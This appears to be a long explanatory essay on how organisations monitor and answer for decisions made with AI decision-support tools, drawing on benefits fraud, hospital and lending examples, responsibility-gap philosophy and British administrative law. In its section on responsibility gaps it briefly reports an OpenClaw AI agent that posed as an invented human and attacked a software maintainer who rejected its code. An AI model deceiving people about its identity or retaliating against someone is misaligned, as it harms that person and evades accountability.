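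The outcomes of accepted applicants may be a poor guide to how refused applicants with similar records would have behaved, because the person who made the decision may have known something that the records leave out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers this problem for judges. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper, and a judge releases 80, of whom 12 commit an offence. If the judge had released all 100, the offence rate could have been anywhere from 12 per cent, with none of the other 20 offending, to 32 per cent, with all of them offending. Narrowing that range to one number requires an assumption, such as that the judge chose among these defendants more or less at random.

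In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) estimate that a lender could raise its profit by about 8 per cent if it corrected for rejected applicants' missing outcomes when deciding what share of applications to accept.

### Evidence the tool has shaped

The outcomes an organisation does observe may also be misleading, because people acted on the tool's output before the outcome occurred. Suppose a hospital tool warns that 100 patients may deteriorate, and 40 of them would do so without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 from deteriorating. Only ten deteriorate, so 90 warnings look like false alarms, including the 30 that led to successful treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) points out that standard monitoring methods ignore this effect.

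If a tool wrongly predicts that certain patients won't benefit from intensive care, doctors may withhold it, and the patients' deaths will make the prediction look correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a model can harm a group of patients this way and still appear to predict well. It also shows that if a model is well calibrated, meaning its predicted risks match the observed rates, both before and after doctors start using it, then it was useless for their decisions because it changed nothing. A hospital therefore can't take steady calibration as proof that a tool is helping.

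In the benefits office, the officers' mistakes can make the tool look more accurate than it is. Suppose they find all 160 real overpayments among the flags but also wrongly accept a tenth of the 980 false alarms. The office then records 258 overpayments, including 98 that never happened. The flags appear to be right 23 per cent of the time instead of 14, and the developer may train the next version on those 98 mistakes.

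DWP's audit counts a referral as correct whenever an official refused the payment, even if the refusal was wrong. The model was 2.27 times as likely to refer people who weren't UK nationals as people who were, and officials refused the referred requests of both groups at about the same rate. Similar refusal rates suggest that a referral is equally good evidence of fraud in each group, provided officials treat both groups fairly. If officials refuse some foreign nationals unfairly, the model could be referring too many of them despite the similar rates.

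### Checking cases at random

The most direct way to find what a tool misses is to check some of the cases it would have let through. If a share *p* of cases contain an error, each randomly chosen case has a probability of 1 − *p* of being free of error, and the chance of seeing at least one error in *n* cases is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Error rate | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error |
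|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.45% | 663 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

When the error rate is low, dividing three by the rate gives the approximate number of cases needed, which is 300 for a rate of 1 per cent. The 0.45 per cent row is for the benefits office, where 40 of the 8,860 unflagged claims contain an overpayment. Checking 663 of them at nine minutes a file would take an officer about 100 hours.

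Even then, she might learn little about how many overpayments the tool missed in total. If she found exactly one, the office could conclude only that the tool had probably missed between one and about 75. The formula also assumes that she recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only half, she needs about 600 cases to have the same chance of catching an error that occurs in 1 per cent of cases.

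*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists reread a random selection of the X-rays that software would clear as normal without a radiologist, because hospitals report too few problems with medical devices for incident reports to be enough. Some hospitals may also use a second AI system to screen the first one's outputs. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends checking both the outputs that such a system accepts and those it rejects, since it may be wrong about either.

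DWP already does something similar by sending officials a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, mixed with high-risk ones. The officials don't see the rating and don't know that the model made the referral. DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as the random sample.

DWP confusingly says that that sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", which can't mean half of each. If half the sample were high-risk requests, its fraud rate would be at least half the model's, and the ratio couldn't exceed 2 except by chance. DWP presumably takes the same fraction of each group or adjusts the figures.

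The ratio also doesn't show how much fraud the model catches. If the sample represents all requests, the share caught is 2.9 times the share of requests that the model refers. A model that referred 5 per cent of requests would catch only about 15 per cent of the fraud. DWP doesn't publish how many requests the model refers. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, states in a letter to Parliament, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure the exact share of fraudulent requests. Schofield puts the fraud in 2024–25 at anywhere from nothing to £60 million. Over three years the model led to about 7,000 refusals and directly saved less than £5 million.

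Random checks burden the people checked. Honest claimants have to answer questions that nothing in their claims prompted, and some wait longer for their money, although in DWP's case the median delay for an approved high-risk request was only a day. To learn whether refused applicants would repay, a bank would have to lend to some of them, and those who defaulted would end up in debt. Hospitals could withhold a tool's warnings for some patients to see what happens, but *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that ethics, regulation or clinical needs may rule this out. It describes a less burdensome alternative in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and software compares them with the tool's predictions. The extracted diagnoses can also be wrong, so someone has to check them.

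### Blind decisions and comparisons between reviewers

In a blind second decision, another officer decides the same claim without seeing the tool's output or the first officer's decision. Suppose officers who see the flags dismiss 60 per cent of them, while officers who see only the files would dismiss 86 per cent of the same claims. The difference measures how much the flags influence decisions. A reviewer who only reread the finished files could easily miss that influence.

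This doubles the work on each sampled claim, and when two officers disagree, someone still has to find out who was right. Because the model's output is hidden from DWP's officials, they can't treat a high-risk request with more suspicion than a randomly chosen one. This protects claimants from automation bias, but it also prevents officials from using the model's evidence in their decisions.

An office can also compare its reviewers if it assigns cases to them at random. If nine officers dismiss about 85 per cent of their flags and the tenth dismisses 40 per cent, the office should re-examine her files, though she could be the only one who is right. In a bank, a lenient loan officer approves some applicants her colleagues would have refused, so the bank can see whether those applicants repay. However, random assignment prevents managers from sending the hardest cases to the most experienced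 staff.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, use agreement between experts to fill in some missing outcomes. If experts consistently refuse a certain kind of case, their agreement can stand in for the outcome that nobody observed. This is reasonable when the experts agree because they are right, but if they share a prejudice, the method would build that prejudice into the tool. The researchers suggest also using their method to investigate this danger.

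### What a useful record contains

A reviewer needs to know the output the officer saw, the evidence available to her, how long she spent, why she followed or overrode the output, and how the case turned out. Someone has to save the output at the time, because a later version of the tool may give a different score. De-Arteaga and colleagues were able to study the Allegheny County malfunction because they could compare the scores the workers saw with the correct ones.

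In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) observes that many organisations can show that a clinician overrode a recommendation but not what she saw or whether she could still intervene. Another contributor, Royce Priem, replied that nobody can reconstruct those facts later unless a system recorded them at the time.

Written reasons are useful but not sufficient, as shown by the analysts who left Claude Code out of their own accounts. Software can also log which documents an officer opened and for how long. These times can mislead, since an easy file takes little time and an officer who knows about the log may leave a file open while she does something else.

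The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (16 June 2026) asks for much less. Agencies must specify what staff should review, who may review it and who gives final approval. They need a log of reviewers and reviewed content only "if deemed appropriate", and for many uses an ordinary sign-off, such as closing a ticket, is enough. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance for British organisations, recommends logging what reviewers considered, what they decided and their reasons for any overrides. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed standard, MedLog, which creates a record each time a medical AI model runs.

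| Item | State of Oregon | ICO | MedLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output shown | Content reviewed, in an optional log | Not specified | Yes |
| Evidence available | No | What the reviewer considered | The model's inputs |
| Time spent | No | No | Possibly, from logs of the patient-record system |
| Reason for following or overriding | No | Yes | Only if the user gives feedback |
| Outcome | No | No | Where feasible |

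Oregon's approach is sensible for low-risk internal work, where keeping a full record of every AI-drafted email would waste time. The policy calls for more detailed safeguards in higher-risk uses but doesn't specify what records to keep. It also allows sampling for repetitive work, such as converting scanned documents to text, but doesn't give a sample size. A reviewer who checked 20 pages would have only an 18 per cent chance of seeing an error that affects one page in a hundred.

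Oregon also expects each reviewer to be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me". That may encourage her to read carefully, but a later investigator would still need to know what the reviewer had read.

### Who notices a malfunction

In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, doctors missed the decline in the tool's performance. The researchers suggested that hospitals and developers could detect a failing tool more easily. A MedLog trial at the University Hospital of Bern in Switzerland supports this. Over 114 days, the hospital logged a tool that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care, covering 212 patients and 223,840 records.

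Clinicians had complained that the tool raised too many alarms just after patients arrived. In the log, 16.5 per cent of all alarms did come in the first hour. These early alarms were about as frequent for patients who stayed stable as for those who later got worse, so they did little to help doctors tell the two groups apart. The hospital stopped sending them to doctors.

The log also revealed a problem that bedside staff couldn't see. The tool uses blood tests for lactate, a sign of failing circulation. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, its risk estimate averaged 0.18 when the last test was under two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could have taken a falling score as a sign of recovery when the tool only lacked recent data. Developers had looked for this effect before deployment and found little, because their test excluded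 periods when measurements were missing.

Noori and colleagues also found that patients had a lactate test within four hours of 74 per cent of alarms, compared with 60 per cent of randomly chosen times. The alarms may have prompted doctors to order tests, which would mean that the tool was changing the data it relies on. But doctors may have ordered the tests because they noticed the same deterioration that set off the alarms.

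At Mount Sinai in New York, MedLog covered a tool's 2.9 million predictions of whether patients would miss appointments. The tool predicted that 32 per cent of patients would miss evening appointments, but 59 per cent did. Those appointments made up only 0.07 per cent of the predictions, so the error would not have been noticeable in an overall average.

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 image-analysis tools that run more than 10,000 times a week. Weekly counts showed that two tools had stopped running. One had received no images since staff changed the label on a type of scan.

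A third tool, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed to produce anything. Specialists then had to prepare the scan from scratch, which typically took 44 minutes, compared with 19 with the tool's help. They reported the failures one by one, and each looked different. When the monitoring team analysed them together at the annual review, it found that the tool couldn't handle large images with very thin slices, many of them from a new type of scanner. The clinic stopped using the tool for such images and began work on a replacement.

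Mayo's examples are mostly failures to run, which are easier to detect than wrong answers. The clinic still depends on staff to report or correct wrong answers. In Bern, too, the investigation of early alarms began with a complaint from bedside staff. A deployer can see patterns across thousands of cases, but often only the person handling a case knows that the output was wrong.

Reviewers can spot some warning signs without knowing the right answer. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems at one healthcare organisation and found that missing or delayed inputs gave earlier warning of trouble than patient outcomes, which took time to reach the records. Calibration often worsened before the systems became worse at ranking patients by risk. Some of that change could be due to doctors acting on the predictions, so a hospital would need to investigate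 before concluding that a model had failed.

Deployers are better placed to detect a malfunction, but they don't always look for one. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* found through interviews that most institutions monitored their tools by improvised methods. One senior hospital official recalled that "about five years ago, we weren't monitoring anything". Developers often don't plan for monitoring either. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after deployment.

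### What a low override rate means

The override rate does not show how many errors staff miss, though managers may use it to judge whether human review is working because it is easy to collect. Suppose two offices each override 2 per cent of their tool's outputs. In one, the tool is wrong twice in 100 cases, and staff catch both errors. In the other, it is wrong 20 times in 100, and staff catch two errors and miss 18, so almost a fifth of that office's decisions are wrong.

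High rates are just as hard to interpret, as the hospital studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* showed. Rates are also hard to compare between organisations. California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, which occur when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. Lin and colleagues note that the companies choose different roads and vehicles, so one may report fewer disengagements because it drives somewhere easier. Similarly, a benefits office could have a low override rate because its claims are simple.

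To tell apart the two offices with 2 per cent override rates, someone has to check outputs that staff accepted. In the office that misses 18 errors, 18 of the 98 accepted outputs are wrong. A random check of 15 of them would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of these errors, and so of finding one, provided the checker recognises it.

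## Whether someone can answer for a decision they did not understand

Suppose a random check of accepted flags shows that the warehouse worker never owed the £300. The office refunds her, and she asks why it demanded the money. The officer can only reply, "The tool flagged your claim, and I don't know how it works." Whether that answer is good enough depends on what the worker wants, which may be an explanation, compensation or someone to blame. The officer could owe her an explanation without deserving any blame.

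### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can be a person or an organisation, and a forum can be a manager, a court, an auditor, a parliament or a professional body. For instance, a benefits officer answers to her supervisor, and the benefits office answers to a tribunal when a claimant appeals.

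For Bovens, accountability differs from volunteering information because it can lead to consequences. The consequences can be informal. Many ombudsmen have no power to punish anyone but still get people redress. An office that publishes a description of its tool is transparent but not yet accountable, because nobody in particular has to examine or judge the description.

Accountability differs from causing a harm, deserving blame for it and being legally liable for it. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a woman who switches on a light and, through an unforeseeable coincidence, electrocutes her neighbour. She caused the harm, but nobody could fairly blame her. Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or accept punishment, and the law sometimes imposes it on people who did nothing wrong.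 Accountability can also require someone who did nothing wrong to explain herself to a forum, so that the forum can establish whether she was at fault.

Philosophers, including Baum and colleagues, often use "accountability" to mean deserving blame. Much of the debate about responsibility for AI concerns blame, so its conclusions don't automatically apply to accountability in Bovens's sense.

### Delegating without deciding to

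Delegating means giving someone else a decision that is yours to make while remaining answerable for it. Bovens describes how voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, with accountability running in the opposite direction. This works because each person can explain herself to whoever delegated to her, which a tool can't do. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *No One to Blame* that nobody can sue an AI system, imprison it or make it feel remorse. If the officer lets the tool decide, any explanation has to come from her or from the people who built and installed it.

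She may delegate the decision without choosing to. In her first week she opens the payroll return for every flag. Six months later she has 40 flags a day and a manager who counts them, so she opens the return only when something looks odd, and eventually she stops opening it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that time pressure, targets and a run of helpful outputs make such reliance rational for the person. He reports from his own research that people who had grown used to direct answers became worse at noticing even obvious errors. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used the word "drifting" for entering a new situation through inertia, without facing it as a choice. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, applies her idea to large life choices such as careers, but it also fits the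 way the officer gradually stopped checking returns.

One way to tell whether the officer has delegated a decision is to ask what would have changed it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) proposes that every important choice should come with the condition that would have reversed it. If the officer writes "I would have closed this flag if the payroll record had shown arrears", her supervisor can check the record. If only the absence of a flag would have changed her decision, she delegated it to the tool.

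Lumbroso developed the idea for people supervising AI agents that write software, and most of his examples come from his own projects, so nobody yet knows how well it would work in a benefits office. He accepts that people can invent a condition afterwards, but an invented condition can fail a check. He also doesn't judge a review by its length, since a reviewer can think carefully before giving a one-word approval.

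### The argument for a responsibility gap

In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability for computer systems. Many people contribute to a system, developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies own software while disclaiming liability for it. Each barrier makes it harder to find a responsible person or hold them to account, but none implies that no one is responsible.

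Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), made the stronger claim that sometimes nobody is responsible. Adapted to decision support, his argument runs as follows:

1. People can fairly blame someone for a harm only if she had enough control over it and enough knowledge of what she was doing.
2. The decision-maker lacked that control or knowledge.
3. The developer and the deployer lacked it too.
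4. There is nobody else to blame, and a tool is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
5. So nobody is to blame.

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. The manual describes what a machine will do, and an operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down her house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is to blame.

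A machine that keeps learning while people use it doesn't fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift's behaviour depended on what it had learned in that building.

Another of Matthias's examples is a tool that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, intended for places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. A healthy patient may suffer badly from a false diagnosis, but Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer, who did the best he could. He rejects the remedy of having an expert check each diagnosis, because if an expert were available, nobody would need the machine.

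Decision-support tools leave the final decision to a person, and Baum and colleagues ask whether that person can be responsible for it. In their example, a personnel manager, Herbert, is considering a job application from April, a Black woman whom a system has ranked last because of her race and sex. If he follows the system's recommendation without knowing the reason for it, he may be responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her, because he didn't know he was doing so. They conclude that someone in Herbert's position needs an explanation of the recommendation before he can be fully responsible for acting on it.

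Jabbour's study complicates that conclusion, because explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. An explanation may give a person the chance to notice an error, and so make it easier to blame her for missing it, without making her much more likely to notice it.

### When ignorance is a fault

A decision-maker who neglects a duty to inform herself can be to blame for what she then does in ignorance. Baum and colleagues call this indirect responsibility. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify its risks. She can't predict or control what it does, and it injures bystanders. She is still to blame because she was careless. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and he challenges those who believe in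 such gaps to specify which situations remain.

Not understanding a tool excuses someone's mistake only if they needed that understanding to avoid the mistake and could not reasonably have obtained it. The benefits officer knows that she doesn't understand how the tool calculates its score, but she can still check the claim by reading the arrears note, asking for payslips or ringing the employer. Herbert, similarly, could have read April's application.

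The premise about developers and deployers has more support. Baum and colleagues give several reasons why developers and deployers may be blameless. A thoroughly tested system can still go wrong when features of a case combine in an unusual way. Developers may be unable to test for bias against a group if their data don't record who belongs to it. Even the best possible tool will make some mistakes. Matthias's reason, that the machine keeps learning, is weaker for tools that don't change after training, because the deployer can test the same version its staff will use.

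However, these reasons concern particular errors. The benefits office could have predicted that about 980 of its 1,140 flags would be false, even though it could not have predicted that the warehouse worker's would be one of them. If it sends demands based on those flags without checking them properly, it is as careless as Königs's engineer. The premise is true only of a deployer that tested its tool, arranged reasonable checks and was still unlucky.

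It can still be hard to work out who in the office was careless. One manager chose the tool, another set the threshold, and a third, who has since left, designed the screen. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with this "problem of many hands". It can treat the organisation as a single actor, hold its head responsible for everyone, hold every member responsible for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. He considers the last the fairest, but a forum that treats the organisation as a single actor can act without first investigating who did what. A tribunal could order the office to explain the demand and refund the £300 while individual blame is still undecided.

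Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements leave a forum with no suitable actor, and that more effort cannot fix this unless the arrangement changes. They base their account on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals and apply it to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. One OpenClaw agent, operating under an invented human identity, attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code, and nobody could identify the person running it. A public benefits office is a much easier case because it has an address, a budget and a legal duty to respond to appeals.

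### Answering without being at fault

Another reply to the argument starts from the duties that come with a role. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but he would wrong the child's parents if he shrugged and called it bad luck. They can demand that he explain what happened, acknowledge his part in it and assure them that he had taken care. Kiener argues that people owe such an answer whenever they cause a harm they had a duty to guard against, even if they did everything the duty required.

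On this view, the benefits officer has to answer to the warehouse worker. The tool's developers and testers, and the managers who bought it, may have to as well. Kiener therefore sees an abundance of responsibility where Matthias sees a gap. Someone who is answerable in this way can avoid blame by showing that she took proper care, whereas strict legal liability applies however careful she was.

Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers don't recognise this as a form of moral responsibility. Some hold that a person answers only for what reflects her own judgment, which the driver's accident does not. But even if Kiener is right, Matthias's conclusion still stands, because it concerns blame. Kiener adds that people must still explain themselves when no one is to blame. Having many people answerable also creates a practical difficulty, because if ten people each owe the worker an account of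 their own small part, she may hear ten partial stories and never learn why she got the letter.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the responsibility gap into four: gaps in culpability, in moral accountability, in public accountability, and in people's active sense of responsibility for preventing harm. An office can have one of these gaps without the others. For example, if everyone agrees that a manager was careless in buying a tool that flagged a worker, there is no gap in culpability, but there is still a gap in public accountability if no one can tell a tribunal why the tool flagged the worker.

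In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technological entities. People do adapt how they assign responsibility, and they may learn to correct a tool or to stop trusting it. But this seems unlikely to help the warehouse worker if she wants an apology, which only a person or an organisation can give.

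### Whether a gap would matter

Baum and colleagues give two reasons for wanting someone to blame. People who expect blame have an incentive to be careful, and people who have been wronged have an interest in someone admitting it. They compare April with Berta, who was harmed by a natural disaster. There may be no one to blame in either case, but April's seems worse because many people were involved in building and using the system that harmed her.

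Königs argues that responsibility gaps, if they exist, aren't a serious worry. He separates blame from a moral duty to compensate, which weakens the concern about incentives. An office that had to refund every wrongly charged claimant and pay for their distress would have a reason to test its tool even if nobody blamed it. But April could be compensated and still not get the admission she wants.

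Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), replies that a gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. He and Königs disagree partly about what "gap" means. Königs says there is a gap when a system's autonomy leaves nobody to blame, whether or not anyone wants to assign blame. Champagne thinks the word already implies that something is missing.

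Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important. If two patients need the last intensive-care bed, a doctor who chooses between them may carry the burden for years, even if she chose well. Delegating the choice to a machine could spare her that burden, but only if people accept that nobody is to blame for the result.

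This argument is humane, but it covers only a small class of decisions. It doesn't help the benefits office, because finding out whether a claimant was overpaid isn't a tragic choice. It also seems to require that people choose openly to delegate. A hospital that announced how it would allocate its last bed would be in a very different position from one whose doctors had fallen into the habit of following a ranking.

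### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask what kind of control would keep people responsible, rather than who is to blame after a failure. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons but intended their account to apply more widely. They argue that being in the loop isn't enough, because a person may lack the information or options to influence what matters, or may not understand what the system can do.

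"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems: A Philosophical Account" proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires that people can always trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

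In the benefits office, the tracking condition applies to the tool and the officer together as one system. The reason for demanding £300 is that the claimant was overpaid by that amount. The system tracks that reason only if the demand stops when the facts show otherwise. Two claims might be identical except that one has a note about February's arrears. If the officer can see the note and has time to read it, the two claims end differently. If her screen shows only the flag, both claimants get the same letter, and the system fails the condition even though an officer signs every demand. The office could test this with pairs of invented files.

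Tracing requires that someone in the chain understood what the tool could do and had the power to act on that understanding. An officer who sees only "possible undeclared earnings" can't be that person. The head of the service might be, if she approved the tool knowing that six in seven flags were false and what her officers could see. If she bought it based on a brochure, and nobody else asked how it performed on ordinary claims, nobody in the office meets the requirement.

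Someone may still be to blame when these conditions aren't met. The head of service had a duty to find out what she was buying, so the lack of control may be her fault. The conditions are most useful before launch, when the office can still change the screen or appoint someone who understands the tool.

### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The comparison is with the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

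In a responsibility gap, nobody deserves blame, whereas in a moral crumple zone, someone is blamed who doesn't deserve it, often in place of someone who does. If the office disciplines the officer for a wrong demand that she couldn't have detected from her screen, she is in a crumple zone, but there is no gap, because the managers who designed the process were careless. The two can also occur together. When a harm is nobody's fault, people may still blame the person whose name is on the letter because she is the easiest to find.

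Baum and colleagues see an advantage in having a human in the loop because she is an "easily detectable and plausible candidate" for responsibility. This is an advantage only if she had real control over the decision. If she did not, being easy to find puts her at risk of being blamed for it anyway. They recognise part of this danger, which is why they also want her to have an explanation.

People in this position may even blame themselves. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each one, software left them one, two, four or six actions to choose from, depending on their group. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with only one action felt less responsible for a crash than the others did, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

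The people with a choice had also made more mistakes in the earlier emergencies, which may have added to their sense of responsibility. Even so, the result suggests that very little choice is enough to make people feel responsible, even when no option would prevent the harm. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering pseudo-choices. For example, a benefits office could give its officers one button to accept a flag and another to accept it with a comment.

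Asking reviewers to accept responsibility in advance, as Oregon does, carries a similar risk. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether a person can close a responsibility gap just by declaring that she takes responsibility. A declaration could plausibly create a duty to explain the decision and help put things right. But it can't give her knowledge she didn't have, and it means little if she would lose her job for refusing to make it.

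### Three officers

The same wrong demand for £300 can call for very different judgments. Suppose that three officers, Adams, Brown and Clark, each send one.

Adams has nine minutes for each flag and can open the payroll record with one click. She knows most flags are false. She sends the demand without opening the record, which contains the arrears note. She had control and could easily have found out what she needed to know, so her ignorance of how the tool works is no excuse. Her manager may share the blame if he praised her for speed and never checked her work.

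If the record had contained no arrears note and nothing else would have alerted her, Adams would have been just as careless, but the demand would have gone out even if she had looked. People could blame her for not looking, but not for causing the demand.

Brown sees only the flag, has 30 seconds for each claim, and has used up her overrides for the day. She had neither the knowledge nor the control that blame requires, so if the office disciplines her, she is in a crumple zone. Most of the blame belongs to the managers who set her quota and limited what her screen shows, since they could foresee that most of the demands would be wrong. Brown may have had a duty to report that the arrangement was unworkable, but how much anyone can expect of her depends on whether she had someone to tell and what she would have risked by speaking up.

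Clark works in an office with a much better tool. The office tested it on a large random sample of its own claims and found that 99 flags in 100 were right. It rechecks a sample every month and writes to claimants before demanding money. Clark follows a flag that turns out to be wrong because an employer's return mixed up two workers with the same name and date of birth. The claimant never answered the letter because she was in hospital. Clark had good grounds for relying on the tool, and no one else in the office was careless either.

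This is the best candidate for a responsibility gap, but the tool's autonomy may not have created it. A careful officer working from paper files could have made the same mistake, and nobody would have been to blame then either. Matthias gives an older example of blameless loss, in which a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm. He says society bears the loss from such accidents collectively. Königs challenges those who defend such gaps to show what a tool's autonomy excuses that ordinary bad luck doesn't.

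Clark's office still has obligations. If it sends 1,000 demands a year and one in 100 is wrong, it knows that about ten people will get a demand for money they don't owe, even though it doesn't know which ten. It should therefore have a quick way to correct mistakes, and it owes each of those people a refund, an explanation and an apology. Without one, it would be careless about harms it could foresee, and someone would be to blame for them.

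### Experts and laboratory tests

People often act on things they don't understand. A doctor who gets a blood test showing high potassium usually can't explain how the laboratory's analyser works, and she isn't expected to. But she knows what high potassium is evidence for and roughly how reliable the test is. She also knows that the result can be falsely high if blood cells burst in the sample, so she repeats the test when the result doesn't fit the patient. The laboratory checks its equipment and answers for its mistakes.

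A person can therefore answer for a decision without understanding how a tool works, as long as she has good grounds for relying on it and understands what its output means. Clark meets this standard, but someone relying on the X-ray tool that got 12 of 21 local cases right would not, even if she knew exactly how its neural network worked.

Unlike a laboratory test, a human expert can answer a doctor's questions. A doctor who consults a cardiologist can ask which part of the scan led to the diagnosis, mention a drug the patient has just started taking, and be told that the case is outside the cardiologist's field. A language model can also answer questions, but its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The cardiologist is also accountable to a disciplinary tribunal. Bovens describes such tribunals as trying to establish how far an individual doctor's performance met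 professional standards.

According to research by Biermann and colleagues, described in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), users can't observe the quality of algorithmic advice, so they judge it by signs such as professional language, a well-designed interface and a confident tone. Patients often can't judge a doctor's advice directly either, but licences, track records and professional discipline give them better evidence than the doctor's manner does. A language model can sound equally confident whether its advice is good or bad, so anyone relying on it needs comparable evidence from tests or past results.

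When a doctor relies on a cardiologist, the two share responsibility. The doctor answers for choosing a suitable specialist and passing on the patient's history, and the cardiologist answers for her opinion. If a tool replaces the cardiologist, the developer or the hospital has to answer for the quality of that opinion. But if the developer's contract disclaims responsibility for accuracy and hospital policy always leaves the final decision to the doctor, that responsibility falls to the doctor, who had no part in forming the opinion and may have had no way to check it.

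## How courts, inquiries and juries have assigned responsibility

A court can't order a tool to explain a decision or pay compensation, so it looks for a person or organisation that had a duty. When a British public body relies on a tool, the duty normally falls on that body. If a benefits office uses one, the legal question is whether the office had enough information to make the decision. The decision isn't unlawful just because the benefits officer doesn't know how the tool works.

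### The duty to inquire

British public bodies must make reasonable inquiries before they decide. The duty takes its name from *Tameside*, a case reported in 1977. Tameside council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which chose pupils by ability, with schools open to everyone. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools but had little time to select the next year's pupils. Teachers threatened not to help with the selection. The Education Secretary doubted that the council could manage without them and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

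The Education Secretary lost in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. He could intervene only if the council was acting unreasonably. Lord Diplock said that a minister must identify the correct question and make a reasonable effort to gather the facts needed to answer it. The Education Secretary knew about the teachers' threat, but he hadn't found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them.

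Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, applies the duty to inquire to officials who rely on AI. The safeguards for automated decisions in Articles 22A to 22D do not apply once a person is meaningfully involved, but the duty to inquire still protects the claimant. Huq argues that where AI materially influences a decision, the authority should look into the tool's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How far it must inquire depends on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the tool.

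In the benefits office, the officer could inquire into the facts herself by asking the warehouse worker for payslips. Only the office could inquire into the tool's reliability, by testing it on a sample of the office's own claims.

The office would also have to ask about the right measure of reliability. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, explains that overall accuracy may be the wrong one when some errors matter more than others. The benefits tool classifies 8,980 of 10,000 claims correctly, so a manager who asked only how accurate it was would be told about 90 per cent. She would learn that six flags in seven are false only if she also asked how many of the flags were correct.

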